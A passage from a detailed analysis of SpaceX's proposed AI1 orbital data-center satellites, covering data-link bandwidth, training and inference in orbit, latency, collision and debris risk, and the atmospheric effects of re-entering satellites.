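Robotic repair doesn't seem to be part of the plan. A repair craft would have to approach an AI1 and dock with it. SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its FCC application, states that the company's satellites "do not conduct proximity operations", meaning deliberate maneuvers close to other spacecraft. SpaceX mentions recycling hardware from retired satellites, but only as a future opportunity.

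Skipping repair makes sense if launches become as cheap as SpaceX hopes. At its target of $185 per kilogram, launching a 2.14-ton replacement would cost about $400,000. It would be difficult to have a robot open a satellite and replace a liquid-cooled tray for less. If launches stay expensive, repair becomes more attractive, but the case for keeping data centers on the ground also becomes stronger.

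Without repair, SpaceX has to deal with hardware failure by replacing whole satellites. How often it would have to do so depends on AI1's design life, which it hasn't published. Its web page promises "continuous upgrades" of processors, which presumably means newer chips in newer satellites. Google's engineers used a five-year life for Starlink satellites. At that rate, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 satellites a year, or about 550 a day, to keep a million in service. An eight-year life would cut this to 125,000 a year, but the average satellite would have older chips and more dead ones.

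Later satellites may fail less often if they carry Terafab chips or Nvidia's Vera Rubin Space-1, a system announced for orbital data centers. The first AI1s will probably use something closer to an ordinary rack, so they will test whether ordinary hardware can last in orbit.

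## Data links, latency and suitable work

AI1's chips would have to exchange data with one another, with chips on other satellites and with customers on the ground. These links differ enormously in speed and support different kinds of work, though critics often merge them into one objection. A large model can still answer questions well on a satellite with slow links to its neighbors, but it could hardly run at all if the links between that satellite's own chips were slow.

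### Link speeds in orbit and on the ground

Nvidia's NVLink wiring lets each of the 72 chips in a GB300 rack send about 7 terabits (trillion bits) per second to the others. The Decoder calls the result a "tightly coupled supercomputer" because the chips work from a shared pool of memory. AI1 should keep this speed in orbit because the whole rack and its wiring would fly in one satellite.

Links between racks are slower. Each chip in a GB300 rack also has a 0.8 Tbps network connection, so the rack can send about 58 Tbps over data center fiber. A Starlink laser carries about 0.1 Tbps over up to 5,400 km, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Even with four such lasers, an AI1 would have less than 1% of a ground rack's bandwidth to other racks. SpaceX advertises "high-speed laser links" on its web page but hasn't published how many each AI1 would carry or how fast they would be.

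Data for customers would travel down through Starlink. SpaceX says in its prospectus that each V3 Starlink satellite is designed for 1 Tbps of capacity to users on the ground.

**Typical bandwidth in each direction**

| Link | In orbit | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to chip, inside one satellite or rack | 7 Tbps per chip, if AI1 keeps the rack's wiring | 7 Tbps per chip |
| Satellite to satellite, or rack to rack | 0.1 Tbps per Starlink laser | 58 Tbps per rack |
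| Satellite to ground, or data center to the internet | 1 Tbps per V3 satellite (design figure) | Tens of Tbps per pair of long-distance fibers |

SpaceX now plans to use the Vera Rubin rack, which doubles both of the GB300's figures and so widens the gap between satellites and ground racks.

### Training against inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. Usually, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the same model. Each group reads different text and calculates a small change to every parameter, and the groups average their changes before starting the next step. A large training run can take about a million steps.

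Meta's training run for Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, gives a sense of what this would require of satellites. A rough calculation from Meta's published figures suggests that each training step took about six seconds on 16,384 chips. It would take 228 AI1s to carry that many chips. If each satellite held a full copy of the model and stored the change to each parameter in two bytes, the changes would total 810 gigabytes per step. Each satellite would have to send about twice that to average them in the standard way.

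**Time for 228 satellites to share one training step (calculated)**

| Bandwidth out of each satellite | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 Tbps, one Starlink laser | 130 seconds |
| 0.8 Tbps, Google's laboratory test | 16 seconds |
| 10 Tbps, Google's target | 1.3 seconds |
| 58 Tbps, a GB300 rack on the ground | 0.2 seconds |

With one Starlink laser each, the satellites would spend about 95% of their time waiting for data. Faster chips would increase that share because they would finish the six seconds of calculation sooner.

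DiLoCo, a training method Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces communication by letting each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. If the 228 satellites did this every 500 steps, the 130-second exchange would follow 50 minutes of calculation and take up about 4% of the total time. The method works best with a small number of groups, so 228 may be too many. Still, the claim that training in orbit is impossible is too strong, at least for models that fit on one satellite.

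Inference is much easier to divide among satellites, because each one can answer requests with its own copy of the model. The 72 chips in one AI1 would have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which leaves plenty of room for customers' conversations.

*AI Infrastructure in Space* is more pessimistic. It argues that large-scale serving, like training, assumes constant fast connections between chips housed together, and that orbital networks can't provide them. That seems right for a satellite with only one or two chips, or for an operator who spreads one model across several racks to save money. The objection is much weaker for AI1, which would house 72 chips together. The paper argues more convincingly that satellites with identical chips can differ in power, temperature and available links, so scheduling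 software can't treat them as interchangeable the way it does racks in a building.

SpaceX's descriptions fit this division of labor. The prospectus defines an AI compute satellite as one that does "data analysis, inference, or other machine learning" work, and it describes the company's Colossus II data centers in and near Memphis as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". AI1 satellites could still contribute to training, because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of practice problems. Generating those attempts is inference, so the satellites could do it and send the resulting text to a training cluster on the ground.

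### Google's formation and SpaceX's rings

Google plans to fly Project Suncatcher's satellites close together so that they can work as one data center. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites, 2 km across, at an average altitude of 650 km, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. All 81 take the same time to circle the Earth. The cluster stretches and turns during each orbit, but gravity brings every satellite almost back to its place in the cluster by the end, so the thrusters need to make only small corrections.

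The satellites have to be close together because laser beams spread with distance. After 5,000 km, a beam from a telescope 10 cm wide covers a circle at least 190 meters across, and an identical telescope at the far end catches at most 1.6 microwatts. Google wants to use equipment that sends 24 wavelengths of light through one fiber in ground data centers, and it needs to receive about 240 microwatts.

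Received power quadruples when the distance halves, so flying the satellites closer together solves the problem. Google calculates that 24 colors of light at 0.4 Tbps each would give 9.6 Tbps in each direction at distances up to about 300 km. At much shorter distances, the beams stay narrow enough for several to fit side by side in the same 10 cm opening. Four fit at 1.25 km and 16 at 320 meters.

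So far, Google has sent 0.8 Tbps each way across a short path on a laboratory bench, with neither end moving. That is eight times the speed of a Starlink laser but only a twelfth of the design speed of 9.6 Tbps. Pointing the lasers may not be the main obstacle, since Google calculates that a 5 km link needs an accuracy commercial laser terminals already achieve. The two prototype satellites due in early 2027 could test a link between them, but not an 81-satellite formation.

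SpaceX's satellites would be much farther apart than Suncatcher's. In a May 29 letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) gave a revised layout that implies gaps of 8 to 9 km between satellites in each sun-synchronous ring and 131 to 139 km in the 30-degree orbits. These distances are all within Google's 300 km limit, so the spacing would not by itself prevent SpaceX from connecting neighbors in the same ring at nearly 10 Tbps if it built lasers of the kind Google proposes.

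The shape of the layout is a bigger obstacle. A satellite in the middle of Google's cluster has eight close neighbors, while one in SpaceX's ring has only two, one ahead and one behind. A satellite in a ring 2 km higher takes slightly longer to circle the Earth and falls almost 20 km behind on every orbit, so any link between the rings would soon have to switch to another satellite.

The Decoder estimates, based on Google's paper, that matching a 1 GW data center would take roughly 10,000 satellites flying a few hundred meters apart. It would take about 8,300 AI1s, which would fill more than one and a half of SpaceX's rings. A signal would take about 73 milliseconds to reach the far side of one ring, compared with a few thousandths of a millisecond to cross a building.

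The Decoder is right that nobody can yet reproduce a large training cluster in orbit, but it goes too far in applying the point to a GB300 rack. One AI1 satellite could hold the whole rack and keep its chips as tightly coupled as they are on the ground. The difficulty would begin only when a job needed a second satellite.

Building a bigger satellite is another way to avoid slow laser links. The design in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* keeps the work on one long spacecraft and uses half-meter copper cables, which carry the same 0.8 Tbps as Google's bench test with much simpler parts. Google's engineers object to single spacecraft too large for any rocket, because people or robots would have to assemble them in orbit and because such spacecraft would be awkward to steer around debris.

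### How long an answer takes to arrive

Light takes 2 ms to travel the 600 km up to AI1. The path is usually longer because a satellite is rarely directly overhead. When a satellite at that altitude is 25 degrees above the horizon, it is about 1,200 km away, which takes light 4 ms. Requests would also pass through the ground network, a Starlink satellite and one or more laser links.

The dawn-dusk orbit adds the most delay. It keeps AI1 above places where the Sun is rising or setting, so a customer on the equator at noon is about a quarter of the way around the world from the nearest satellite in that orbit. The laser path would be at least 11,000 km. Customers at higher latitudes have a shorter path because the orbit passes close to the poles.

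**Delay between a customer and AI1 (estimates)**

| Part of the trip | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Ground network | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Ground station to Starlink satellite | 2 ms | 4 ms |
| Lasers to AI1 | 3 ms, for 1,000 km | 48 ms, for 11,000 km plus 30% for detours |
| **One way** | **10 ms** | **72 ms** |
| **Round trip** | **20 ms** | **144 ms** |

Equipment along the way would add some delay. ABI Research's *SpaceX's IPO* gives Starlink's median latency (network delay) as about 25 ms without a detour to a data center satellite, so the short path would probably take 30 ms or more in practice. SpaceX calls its sun-synchronous orbit "low-latency", a term its prospectus uses for networks below 70 ms. The long path would take twice the 70 ms limit if that limit refers to a round trip, as latency figures for internet services usually do.

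Bilén and Zuo argue that interactive AI is too sensitive to delay for orbit, but this looks wrong for chatbots. A large model often takes half a second or more to begin its answer and several seconds to finish, and a model that reasons before answering can take minutes. The words arrive in a continuous stream, so the customer waits for the network only once. Even the long path would add only about 2% to a seven-second answer. A customer in Europe who uses a data center in the western United States already has a round trip of roughly 150 ms.

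Their argument is stronger for voice. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation, and the long path would use up most of that before the model had done anything. Fast video games and remote control of robots would suffer too. AI agents are in between, because they often stop to fetch a file or run a program on another computer. An agent that did this 200 times would lose about 29 seconds on the long path, which is a nuisance in a two-minute task but trivial in a three-hour one.

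AI1's motion should add little delay. The satellite travels about 4,500 km during a ten-minute conversation, which could add up to 15 ms each way. Moving the conversation to a closer satellite would often cause a longer delay, because its working memory would have to move too. With a model like Llama 3, a conversation of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) builds up about 50 gigabytes of working memory, which a 25-gigabit-per-second laser link would take 16 seconds to transfer.

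### How much traffic the work creates

Text contains little data relative to the computation needed to produce it. In the estimates below, a gigabit per second (Gbps) is a thousandth of a terabit per second.

**Traffic to and from one AI1 (estimates)**

| Work | Assumption | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A million tokens written a second, and ten times as many read | 0.35 Gbps |
| Video generation | Each chip produces one 4K stream | 1.4 Gbps |
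| Video analysis | Each chip watches 50 high-definition streams | 18 Gbps |
| Model updates | A new one-terabyte model every day | 0.09 Gbps |

All of these would fit through a link that SpaceX already sells. Starcloud has ordered Starlink Mini Lasers, which carry up to 25 Gbps over as much as 4,000 km, and plans to put two on each of its 200 kW satellites. In ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*, Philip Johnston says that this is more outside connectivity per watt than the average ground data center has. Johnston has a commercial interest in selling satellites, but the estimates support his main point. As long as AI1 runs only inference, it needs enormous bandwidth between its own chips but rather little to the outside world.

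Video analysis uses the most link capacity, because the customer has to send all the footage to orbit before the model can analyze it. A company with thousands of security cameras would do better to analyze the video near the cameras.

Updating the models is also manageable. Sending one terabyte through a 25 Gbps laser takes a little over five minutes. Sending a separate copy from the ground to each of a million satellites would occupy a 1 Tbps link for 93 days, but SpaceX could send up a few copies and have the satellites relay them by laser.

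Operators can also send only the parts of a program that have changed. *AI Infrastructure in Space* reports a trial of SateLight, a system that does this, on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2. In the trial, SateLight cut the transmission time for application updates by 57% on average, and every update arrived correctly. The saving would probably be smaller for a retrained AI model, because training can change nearly all of the parameters.

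### The route to the ground

SpaceX plans to send almost all data traffic through Starlink. In its application, as quoted in the FCC's February notice, the company says lasers will carry traffic to Starlink's "high capacity (petabit)" mesh of satellites, which will then transmit it to "authorized earth stations on the ground". Starlink satellites transmit to the ground by radio.

AI1's own radio would normally be off. In its May letter, SpaceX calls it "cold backup only" and says that usually no satellites would be transmitting with it. The company did ask for some room to send customers' data by radio, for example to retrieve AI results before it disposes of a satellite, but the license excludes routine data, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. If an AI1's lasers failed, SpaceX could still steer the satellite but could not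 sell the use of its working computer, so spare lasers look like a cheap precaution.

Clouds are a weak objection to this plan. They block lasers, but Starlink's radio signals pass through them. Heavy rain weakens those signals, but Starlink can send the data to a station somewhere drier. Clouds would matter more to Google, which expects to need laser links to the ground eventually. NASA's TBIRD mission set the record for a laser link from low Earth orbit to the ground in 2023, at 200 Gbps. The usual remedy for cloud cover is to build several stations far apart. If each station were under cloud 40% of the time, independently of the others, four stations would all be blocked 2.6% of the time and eight less than 0.1%.

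Starlink would have ample capacity at first. A thousand AI1s working on text would need about 0.35 Tbps, a third of one V3 satellite's design capacity. The full million would need 350 Tbps for text or about 1,440 Tbps for generated video, the entire downlink capacity of 350 or 1,440 V3s, respectively. SpaceX would need considerably more satellites because Starlink's internet customers use the same capacity and each satellite spends much of its time over oceans.

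The laser mesh could fill up sooner than the downlinks. If each message crosses five laser links, text from a million AI1s would need 1,750 Tbps of mesh capacity, which is more than the mesh has if "petabit" means a total of 1,000 Tbps. The AI1s' own lasers would add capacity as the fleet grows, but SpaceX hasn't shown how much.

Relying on Starlink also creates a single point of failure. In July 2025, a software fault took Starlink offline around the world for about two and a half hours. A similar fault would cut off every AI1 at once.

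### Work that suits orbit first

Even cautious researchers see a use for computers in orbit for processing data collected there. Satellites that photograph the Earth often collect more images than they can send down, and many show only clouds. The European Space Agency's Φsat-1 used AI on board to discard poor or cloudy images before transmission, which saved bandwidth. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends that satellites handle this kind of filtering and urgent tasks, while training and long-term storage stay on the ground. Starcloud lists similar early uses, including wildfire detection and weather forecasting.

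These uses are sensible, but they need very little computing by AI1's standards. Planet, which photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day, collects roughly 30 terabytes of images in that time. That averages less than 3 Gbps, so a single AI1 could receive all of it through one Starlink Mini Laser. The imaging satellites would need compatible lasers, however. Φsat-1 did its filtering on board, using a chip that draws only a watt or two. Starcloud's second satellite, which Michigan Public reported would generate about 8 kW, seems closer to the right size for this market than a 120 kW AI1.

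Image processing could make a good first demonstration, but it can't provide enough work for thousands of AI1s. SpaceX would have to use them for ordinary AI work sent from the ground. The best candidates are jobs that involve little data and aren't urgent, such as reading documents in bulk, running coding agents for hours or producing practice attempts for models in training. Ground data centers can do all of those jobs too, so SpaceX would have to offer a lower price or better availability.

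## Collisions, debris and re-entry

An AI1 satellite that fails in orbit keeps moving at about 7.5 km per second, with panels 70 meters across, until drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings it down. How long that takes, and what it might hit on the way, depends mostly on its altitude when it failed.

SpaceX has a strong safety record with Starlink, and even some of its critics say so. But Starmind would have about a hundred times as many satellites as Starlink has now. They would be larger, and nearly all would fly higher.

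### Where the satellites would fly

SpaceX gave the FCC the following layout on March 16. A shell is a set of satellites at one altitude, and a plane is a single ring around the Earth.

**SpaceX's representative layout, March 2026**

| Altitude | Tilt from the equator | Shells | Planes per shell | Satellites per plane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | 29.32–30.5° | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
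| 707–744 km | 97.13–98.22° (sun-synchronous) | 22 | 1 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | 29.36–30.5° | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | 99.36–99.45° (sun-synchronous) | 22 | 1 | 11,539 | 253,858 |
| **All groups** | | | | | **998,240** |

The altitude ranges of the tilted and near-polar orbits overlap between 707 and 718 km and between 967 and 978 km, so satellites in one group would cross the paths of satellites in the other. SpaceX can separate them by giving each shell its own altitude, but the shells are only one or two kilometers apart.

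Other operators use these altitudes too. The Landsat satellites, which have photographed the Earth's land for the US government since the 1970s, now fly at 705 km, inside the lowest group.

SpaceX has since revised this layout, but the estimates below use the March figures because they give a satellite count for every group.

### How long a dead satellite stays up

Air gets thinner very quickly with height, and drag weakens in proportion. At 700 km the air is roughly 20 times thinner than at 500 km, and at 1,000 km it is more than 200 times thinner.

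AI1 has an advantage here because it would be very light for its size, so air drag on its panels would slow it quickly. The table is based on an assumed mass of 2.1 tons, 600 square meters of solar array, 110 square meters of radiator, and an average of about 350 square meters facing the airflow as the satellite tumbles. The compact satellite in the last column has much less area for its weight, as older spacecraft often do.

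**Time for a dead satellite to fall out of orbit (calculated for average solar activity)**

| Starting altitude | AI1 | Compact satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 2 months | 2 years |
| 600 km | 9 months | 12 years |
| 700 km | 3 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 km | 75 years | 1,200 years |

These orbital decay times are rough estimates. An active Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which can shorten them several-fold, and a quiet Sun lengthens them. If AI1 weighs 4.6 tons, as it might with existing hardware, its decay times would roughly double.

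A dead AI1 satellite would stay in orbit for months if it were below 600 km, and for a few years if it were in the two lower groups of the March layout. In the two upper groups, where SpaceX put half the fleet, it would probably stay in orbit beyond the lifetimes of the people who launched it.

### The objections

Hugh Lewis, the astronautics professor who expects AI1's cooling pumps to fail often, also worries about its size, since a larger satellite is more likely to be hit. He notes that SpaceX has been lowering its Starlink satellites for safety. The company is moving about 4,400 of them from 550 to 480 km during 2026 because there is less debris at the lower altitude, according to *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites*. That is hard to reconcile with sending larger satellites to 700 km and above.

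Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a widely used catalog of objects in orbit, argues that even if only a small percentage of a million satellites failed, that would still be a lot of satellites. He calls each one that fails at high altitude a "space mine".

NASA, Amazon and Viasat all raised the risk of collisions in comments to the FCC. NASA also commented on end-of-life disposal, debris and the effect on launch windows, and said it needed details of the orbits and the deployment schedule to plan its own launches. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other companies' rockets. Viasat and Amazon also submitted risk analyses, which SpaceX dismissed because they assumed failure rates and orbits it considers unrealistic.

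The most useful of the outside filings is probably the Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026). The foundation works on keeping space usable and doesn't sell satellite services. It praises SpaceX's conservative avoidance maneuvers, disposal record and openness with data, but argues that these don't settle the matter because the FCC's safety limits apply to one satellite at a time. Those limits weren't designed for adding a million satellites to the slightly under 15,000 that were working in low Earth orbit when the foundation wrote.

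### SpaceX's answer

SpaceX thanked NASA for its input and promised to share deployment schedules and orbital data. It was much ruder to its competitors, whom it accused of "fearmongering" and of failing at "basic math". Its main points were these:

- The full constellation would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km.
- The satellites would stay in narrow altitude bands, none more than 50 km deep, which leaves the rest of low orbit free for others.
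- SpaceX has more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience and only one inactive satellite in orbit.
- It would deploy satellites at low altitudes first, so that a design fault would show up where a dead satellite falls quickly.

In its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, SpaceX promises to move a satellite whenever the chance of a collision reaches 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the 1 in 10,000 threshold that NASA's handbook suggests. SpaceX aims for each maneuver to reduce the chance to 1 in a million or lower.

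Initial deployment at a low altitude is the best of these answers. By the estimates above, an AI1 that failed at 500 km would re-enter in about two months. But the plan can't reveal faults that take years to appear, such as a slow coolant leak or a thruster that wears out.

The claim that one inactive Starlink satellite remains in orbit is impressive but doesn't apply well to higher orbits. Nearly all Starlink satellites fly below 600 km, where atmospheric drag removes dead ones, so the number left in orbit is a poor measure of how many have failed. At 1,000 km, failed satellites would accumulate.

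Amazon's description of the satellites as a "wall" is an exaggeration, but other companies would depend on SpaceX's position data to launch through them. US launch rules let an operator either keep 25 km from working satellites or show by calculation that a collision is very unlikely. If a rocket climbed through all four groups on a slanting path, with 300 km of it inside the bands, about eight satellites on average would be within 25 km of that path, but the chance of one coming within 1 km would be only about 1%. Keeping 25 km away would be practically useless as an option above 700 km, but the calculation would still work as long as SpaceX's data were accurate and up to date.

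### What the 0.005% measures

SpaceX explains the volume figure in a footnote. It draws a tube 1 km wide around each orbital plane, adds up the volume of the tubes and divides the sum by the total volume between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude, about 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers.

The arithmetic is right. The March layout has 1,544 orbital planes (750 in each tilted group and 22 in each sun-synchronous one). A tube 1 km wide around an orbit 7,200 km from the Earth's center has a volume of about 35,500 cubic kilometers, so all the tubes together take up about 55 million cubic kilometers, or 0.005% of the total volume.

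But the figure doesn't depend on the number of satellites, because a tube has the same volume whether it holds ten or 11,000. The sun-synchronous half of the fleet takes up only 44 of the 1,544 tubes. SpaceX could double that half to a million satellites and still report about 0.005% if it put the new ones in the same tubes.

Satellites move, which is another reason volume share doesn't measure collision risk. Cars cover a tiny share of a country's land at any moment but still collide at junctions. In each tilted shell, 30 rings cross one another twice per orbit, and a satellite that has lost control doesn't stay in its tube.

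The narrow bands are a fair concession to competitors, who get the other altitudes. But they increase the density of satellites inside the bands, contrary to SpaceX's claim that they "minimize local density". The four groups take up about 7% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 km, so density inside them is about 15 times what it would be if SpaceX spread the fleet evenly through that volume.

### One dead AI1

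A simple formula, borrowed from the physics of gases, gives the expected rate of collisions for one object moving through a crowd:

rate = density × cross-section × relative speed

Here it is for one uncontrolled AI1 in the 707 to 744 km group, if no other satellite moved out of its way.

| Input | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.0000104 per cubic km | 244,882 satellites spread evenly through 23.5 billion cubic km |
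| Cross-section | 0.0014 square km | A rectangle of SpaceX's published span and height, 70 by 20 m |
| Relative speed | 10 km per second | Orbits crossing at random angles |
| **Rate** | **4.6 collisions a year** | |

That is about one every 11 weeks. The cross-section may well be too small, because two objects 70 meters long can touch even when their centers pass tens of meters apart. A more careful figure could be two or three times higher.

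The biggest simplification is assuming random angles. SpaceX seems to plan to put all 22 rings in this group in almost the same plane, with every satellite orbiting in the same direction. A dead satellite would drift among neighbors moving at nearly the same velocity, so it would hit them at a few meters per second or less. Collisions would be about as frequent as with random angles, because the satellites are also packed into one plane, but they would be far less violent and would probably result in broken panels.

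This would change as the satellite sank. An orbit's plane rotates slightly faster at lower altitude, so after a year the dead satellite's plane would be one or two degrees off its neighbors', and it would cross their paths at around 200 meters per second. By NASA's usual threshold, two satellites of equal mass shatter if they collide at about 280 meters per second or more, so a collision at 200 might still leave them mostly in one piece.

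A satellite that died at 725 km, in the middle of the group, would sink to 718 km in about five months. The main danger begins there, because it would enter the tilted group below and spend another year and a half among satellites crossing its path at 8 to 13 km per second. Without avoidance maneuvers, the formula gives about six collisions on the way through, and the first would probably destroy both satellites.

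SpaceX would steer its working satellites around a dead AI1, which is large enough to track easily by radar. On the same assumptions as the table, working satellites would pass within 1 km of the dead one about 28 times a day. If the predicted distance is uncertain by about 300 meters, nearly all of those passes would exceed the collision probability at which SpaceX maneuvers, 1 in 100,000. One dead AI1 could therefore force some 10,000 maneuvers a year. The whole Starlink fleet made about 144,000 in the six months to May 2025, so roughly 30 dead AI1s would require maneuvers at the same rate.

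That's manageable for SpaceX, which has automated the job. But large, light panels that help a dead satellite fall also make its path harder to predict, because drag changes as it tumbles, and the added uncertainty leads to more maneuvers.

The small risks left after each maneuver would also add up. If each of 10,000 maneuvers left a collision risk of exactly 1 in a million, every dead satellite would still have a 1% chance of a collision each year. Most maneuvers should leave much less risk, so 1% is an upper limit, but it would be a worrying one with thousands of dead satellites.

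A loss of control across the whole fleet would be far worse. If all the satellites in this one group were drifting at random, the formula gives about one collision a minute. But an orderly ring takes days to start losing its order and much longer to become random, so an outage of a few hours, like Starlink's in July 2025, should be harmless. An outage that lasted for weeks, for example after a severe solar storm, might not be.

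### When neither satellite can move

Two dead satellites can't avoid each other, because at least one must be working to move out of the way. McDowell's small percentages matter most for these collisions, because the number of possible pairs of dead satellites grows with the square of how many there are.

The table shows how many dead satellites a fleet of a million would leave in orbit if 0.1%, 1% or 3% of them failed before disposal. The last two columns cover only the 946 to 978 km group, where a dead satellite would typically stay in its own band for most of a decade. Satellites in that group cross one another at an average relative speed of about 4.7 km per second.

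**Dead satellites after one generation of Starmind, and collisions among them (calculated)**

| Share that fail before disposal | Dead satellites, whole fleet | Dead satellites, 946–978 km | Collisions a year among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 60 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 7,500 | 540 |

The last figure isn't a forecast, because SpaceX or the FCC would surely have stopped long before then. Many of the collisions would also be between panels. But the only accidental collision so far between two intact satellites at orbital speed was in 2009, when an Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian satellite collided over Siberia, leaving about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, a similar collision would happen in this one band every 20 months.

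To limit collisions to one every ten years, SpaceX would need to lose no more than about 1 satellite in 2,500, and that counts only a single generation. Because the satellites have a five-year design life, SpaceX would launch a new million every five years, with the dead ones from the previous million still in orbit. At a 1% failure rate, a fleet kept at full size for 20 years would have roughly 24,000 dead satellites in orbit, most of them in the two upper groups.

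A disposal failure rate of 1 in 2,500 looks possible for an exceptionally well-run fleet after several years of practice, but it doesn't look like a safe assumption for a first design. SpaceX tells the FCC that it has demonstrated a planned disposal success of "greater than 99%", which implies only a failure rate below 1 in 100, though Starlink's actual success rate could be well above 99%. Testing each satellite at low altitude before raising it would remove many of the early failures, and AI1 is supposed to have redundant propulsion. However, its liquid loops and folding panels give it more ways to fail than a Starlink satellite has.

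This rough calculation uses one average density and leaves out the fragments, which would go on to hit other satellites. The Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to require a proper analysis of the whole system. SpaceX said in March that it would analyze "individual and system level" collision risks as the design matured and once it had chosen its altitudes. That is a reasonable way to do the engineering, but it is odd to request a license before doing the analysis.

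### Limits written for one satellite

The rest of SpaceX's debris plan has the same problem. The company commits to the usual limits, some from FCC rules and one of its own for disposal orbits. Each limit seems strict for a single satellite, but the risk it allows adds up across a million of them.

**SpaceX's per-satellite limits applied to a million satellites**

| Event | Limit for one satellite | Most that would fit within the limit |
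|---|---|---|
| Collision with a large object | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss of control after a hit by small debris | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Failed disposal | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Person hurt by falling pieces | 1 in 10,000 | 100, if every satellite re-enters |
| Collision within 100 years in a disposal orbit | 1 in 100 | 10,000, if every satellite goes there |

The foundation works through the disposal row and makes the same point about large collisions and casualties. These are the worst outcomes that would still comply, and SpaceX expects to do much better. It treats the collision risk of a working satellite as zero, which the FCC's guidance allows for satellites that can steer out of the way. Still, a regulator that checks only the middle column could approve a fleet whose satellites each comply but together do serious damage.

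Small debris deserves more attention than it gets. Operators can't track most pieces under 10 cm, so satellites can't dodge them, and AI1 would expose hundreds of square meters to them. Most hits would only make a hole in a solar panel. The serious hits would be those that disable the thrusters or the flight computer, but these parts are few and small, so shielding them is quite practical.

Leaking coolant can also become debris. In the 1980s, Soviet nuclear-powered satellites released drops of liquid metal coolant, some of which are still in orbit near 900 km. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites contain no liquid that would persist as droplets. That is consistent with using ammonia as the coolant, since ammonia evaporates at once in a vacuum and so does little harm after a leak.

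### Burning up the old ones

If every satellite eventually re-enters, then in a fleet of steady size as many come down each day as go up.

**Re-entries needed to keep a million satellites in service (calculated, at 2.14 tons each)**

| Design life | Re-entries a day | Mass a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 548 | 1,170 tons |
| 8 years | 342 | 730 tons |
| 10 years | 274 | 590 tons |

In 2025, one or two Starlink satellites re-entered the atmosphere on a typical day. Natural meteoroids and dust bring in a few tens of tons of material a day by most estimates. If the AI1 satellites each lasted five years, their re-entries would bring in more than 20 times as much.

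A satellite's composition matters as much as its mass. Satellites contain far more aluminum than meteoroids, which have little. When a satellite burns up, much of its aluminum turns into tiny aluminum oxide particles high in the atmosphere, which drift down toward the ozone layer over years. There they could speed up the reactions by which chlorine destroys ozone, and change temperatures by absorbing or reflecting sunlight. The heat of re-entry also produces nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone.

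Scientists who sampled the stratosphere from a NASA aircraft in 2023 found that about a tenth of the larger sulfuric acid particles already contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft. They could not say how much harm the metals do.

A team at the University of Southern California estimated in 2024 that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of aluminum oxide when it burns up on re-entry. At the same ratio, 200,000 AI1s re-entering each year would leave about 51,000 tons, compared with the 360 tons a year the team projected for the large constellations planned at the time. The ratio may be too high for AI1, which would contain a lot of silicon and copper, but even a tenth of that amount would be far outside anything atmospheric scientists have measured. Nobody can confidently predict the effects, and the possibility of serious ozone damage seems a good reason not to learn them by deploying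 at full scale.

In its March reply, SpaceX calls questions about re-entry reasonable and acknowledges gaps in the science. It plans to time some re-entries to coincide with scientists' measurement campaigns, which would help because researchers rarely know in advance where and when a satellite will burn up.

SpaceX also promises to deploy in phases. Early operations would involve a "significantly smaller number" of satellites and re-entries than the license allows, so that the company can compare the models with real data and adjust before growing. This is the right approach, but SpaceX did not say how many satellites the first phase would include or what measurements would make it slow down, and it named nobody outside the company who could make that decision. The Secure World Foundation asked the FCC for a phased license with benchmarks SpaceX would have to meet before expanding, which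 would have made the promise enforceable.

Debris that survives re-entry is a separate risk. SpaceX says that either nothing will reach the ground with more than 15 joules of energy, about that of a 1.5 kg book dropped from one meter, or the chance of hurting someone will be below 1 in 10,000 per satellite. With 200,000 re-entries a year, the second option would permit up to 20 casualties a year on average. Only the first option is acceptable for a fleet this large, and a rack full of copper cold plates will make it harder to meet than it is for Starlink.

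### Sending them up instead

SpaceX told the FCC that it wants to raise some old satellites into disposal orbits above 2,000 km and send others into orbit around the Sun, rather than burn them all up. It said that these satellites wouldn't have to pass through the crowded lower orbits again and would put no metal into the atmosphere.

A 2.14-ton AI1 near 985 km would need about 42 kg of argon to spiral up past 2,000 km, compared with about 32 kg to come down. Leaving Earth's gravity to orbit the Sun would take roughly 730 kg with the same thrusters, about a third of the satellite's weight. SpaceX therefore seems unlikely to send more than a few satellites into solar orbit unless it builds some kind of tug.

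Most of the satellites that don't re-enter would probably end up just above 2,000 km. SpaceX promises that they would take more than 200 years to sink back below that altitude, and it hopes eventually to recycle them. The Secure World Foundation objects that this would create a lasting population of dead objects in a region that is now fairly empty. If SpaceX moved each satellite in the upper half of the fleet there at the end of its five-year life, it would add 100,000 satellites a year to the region.

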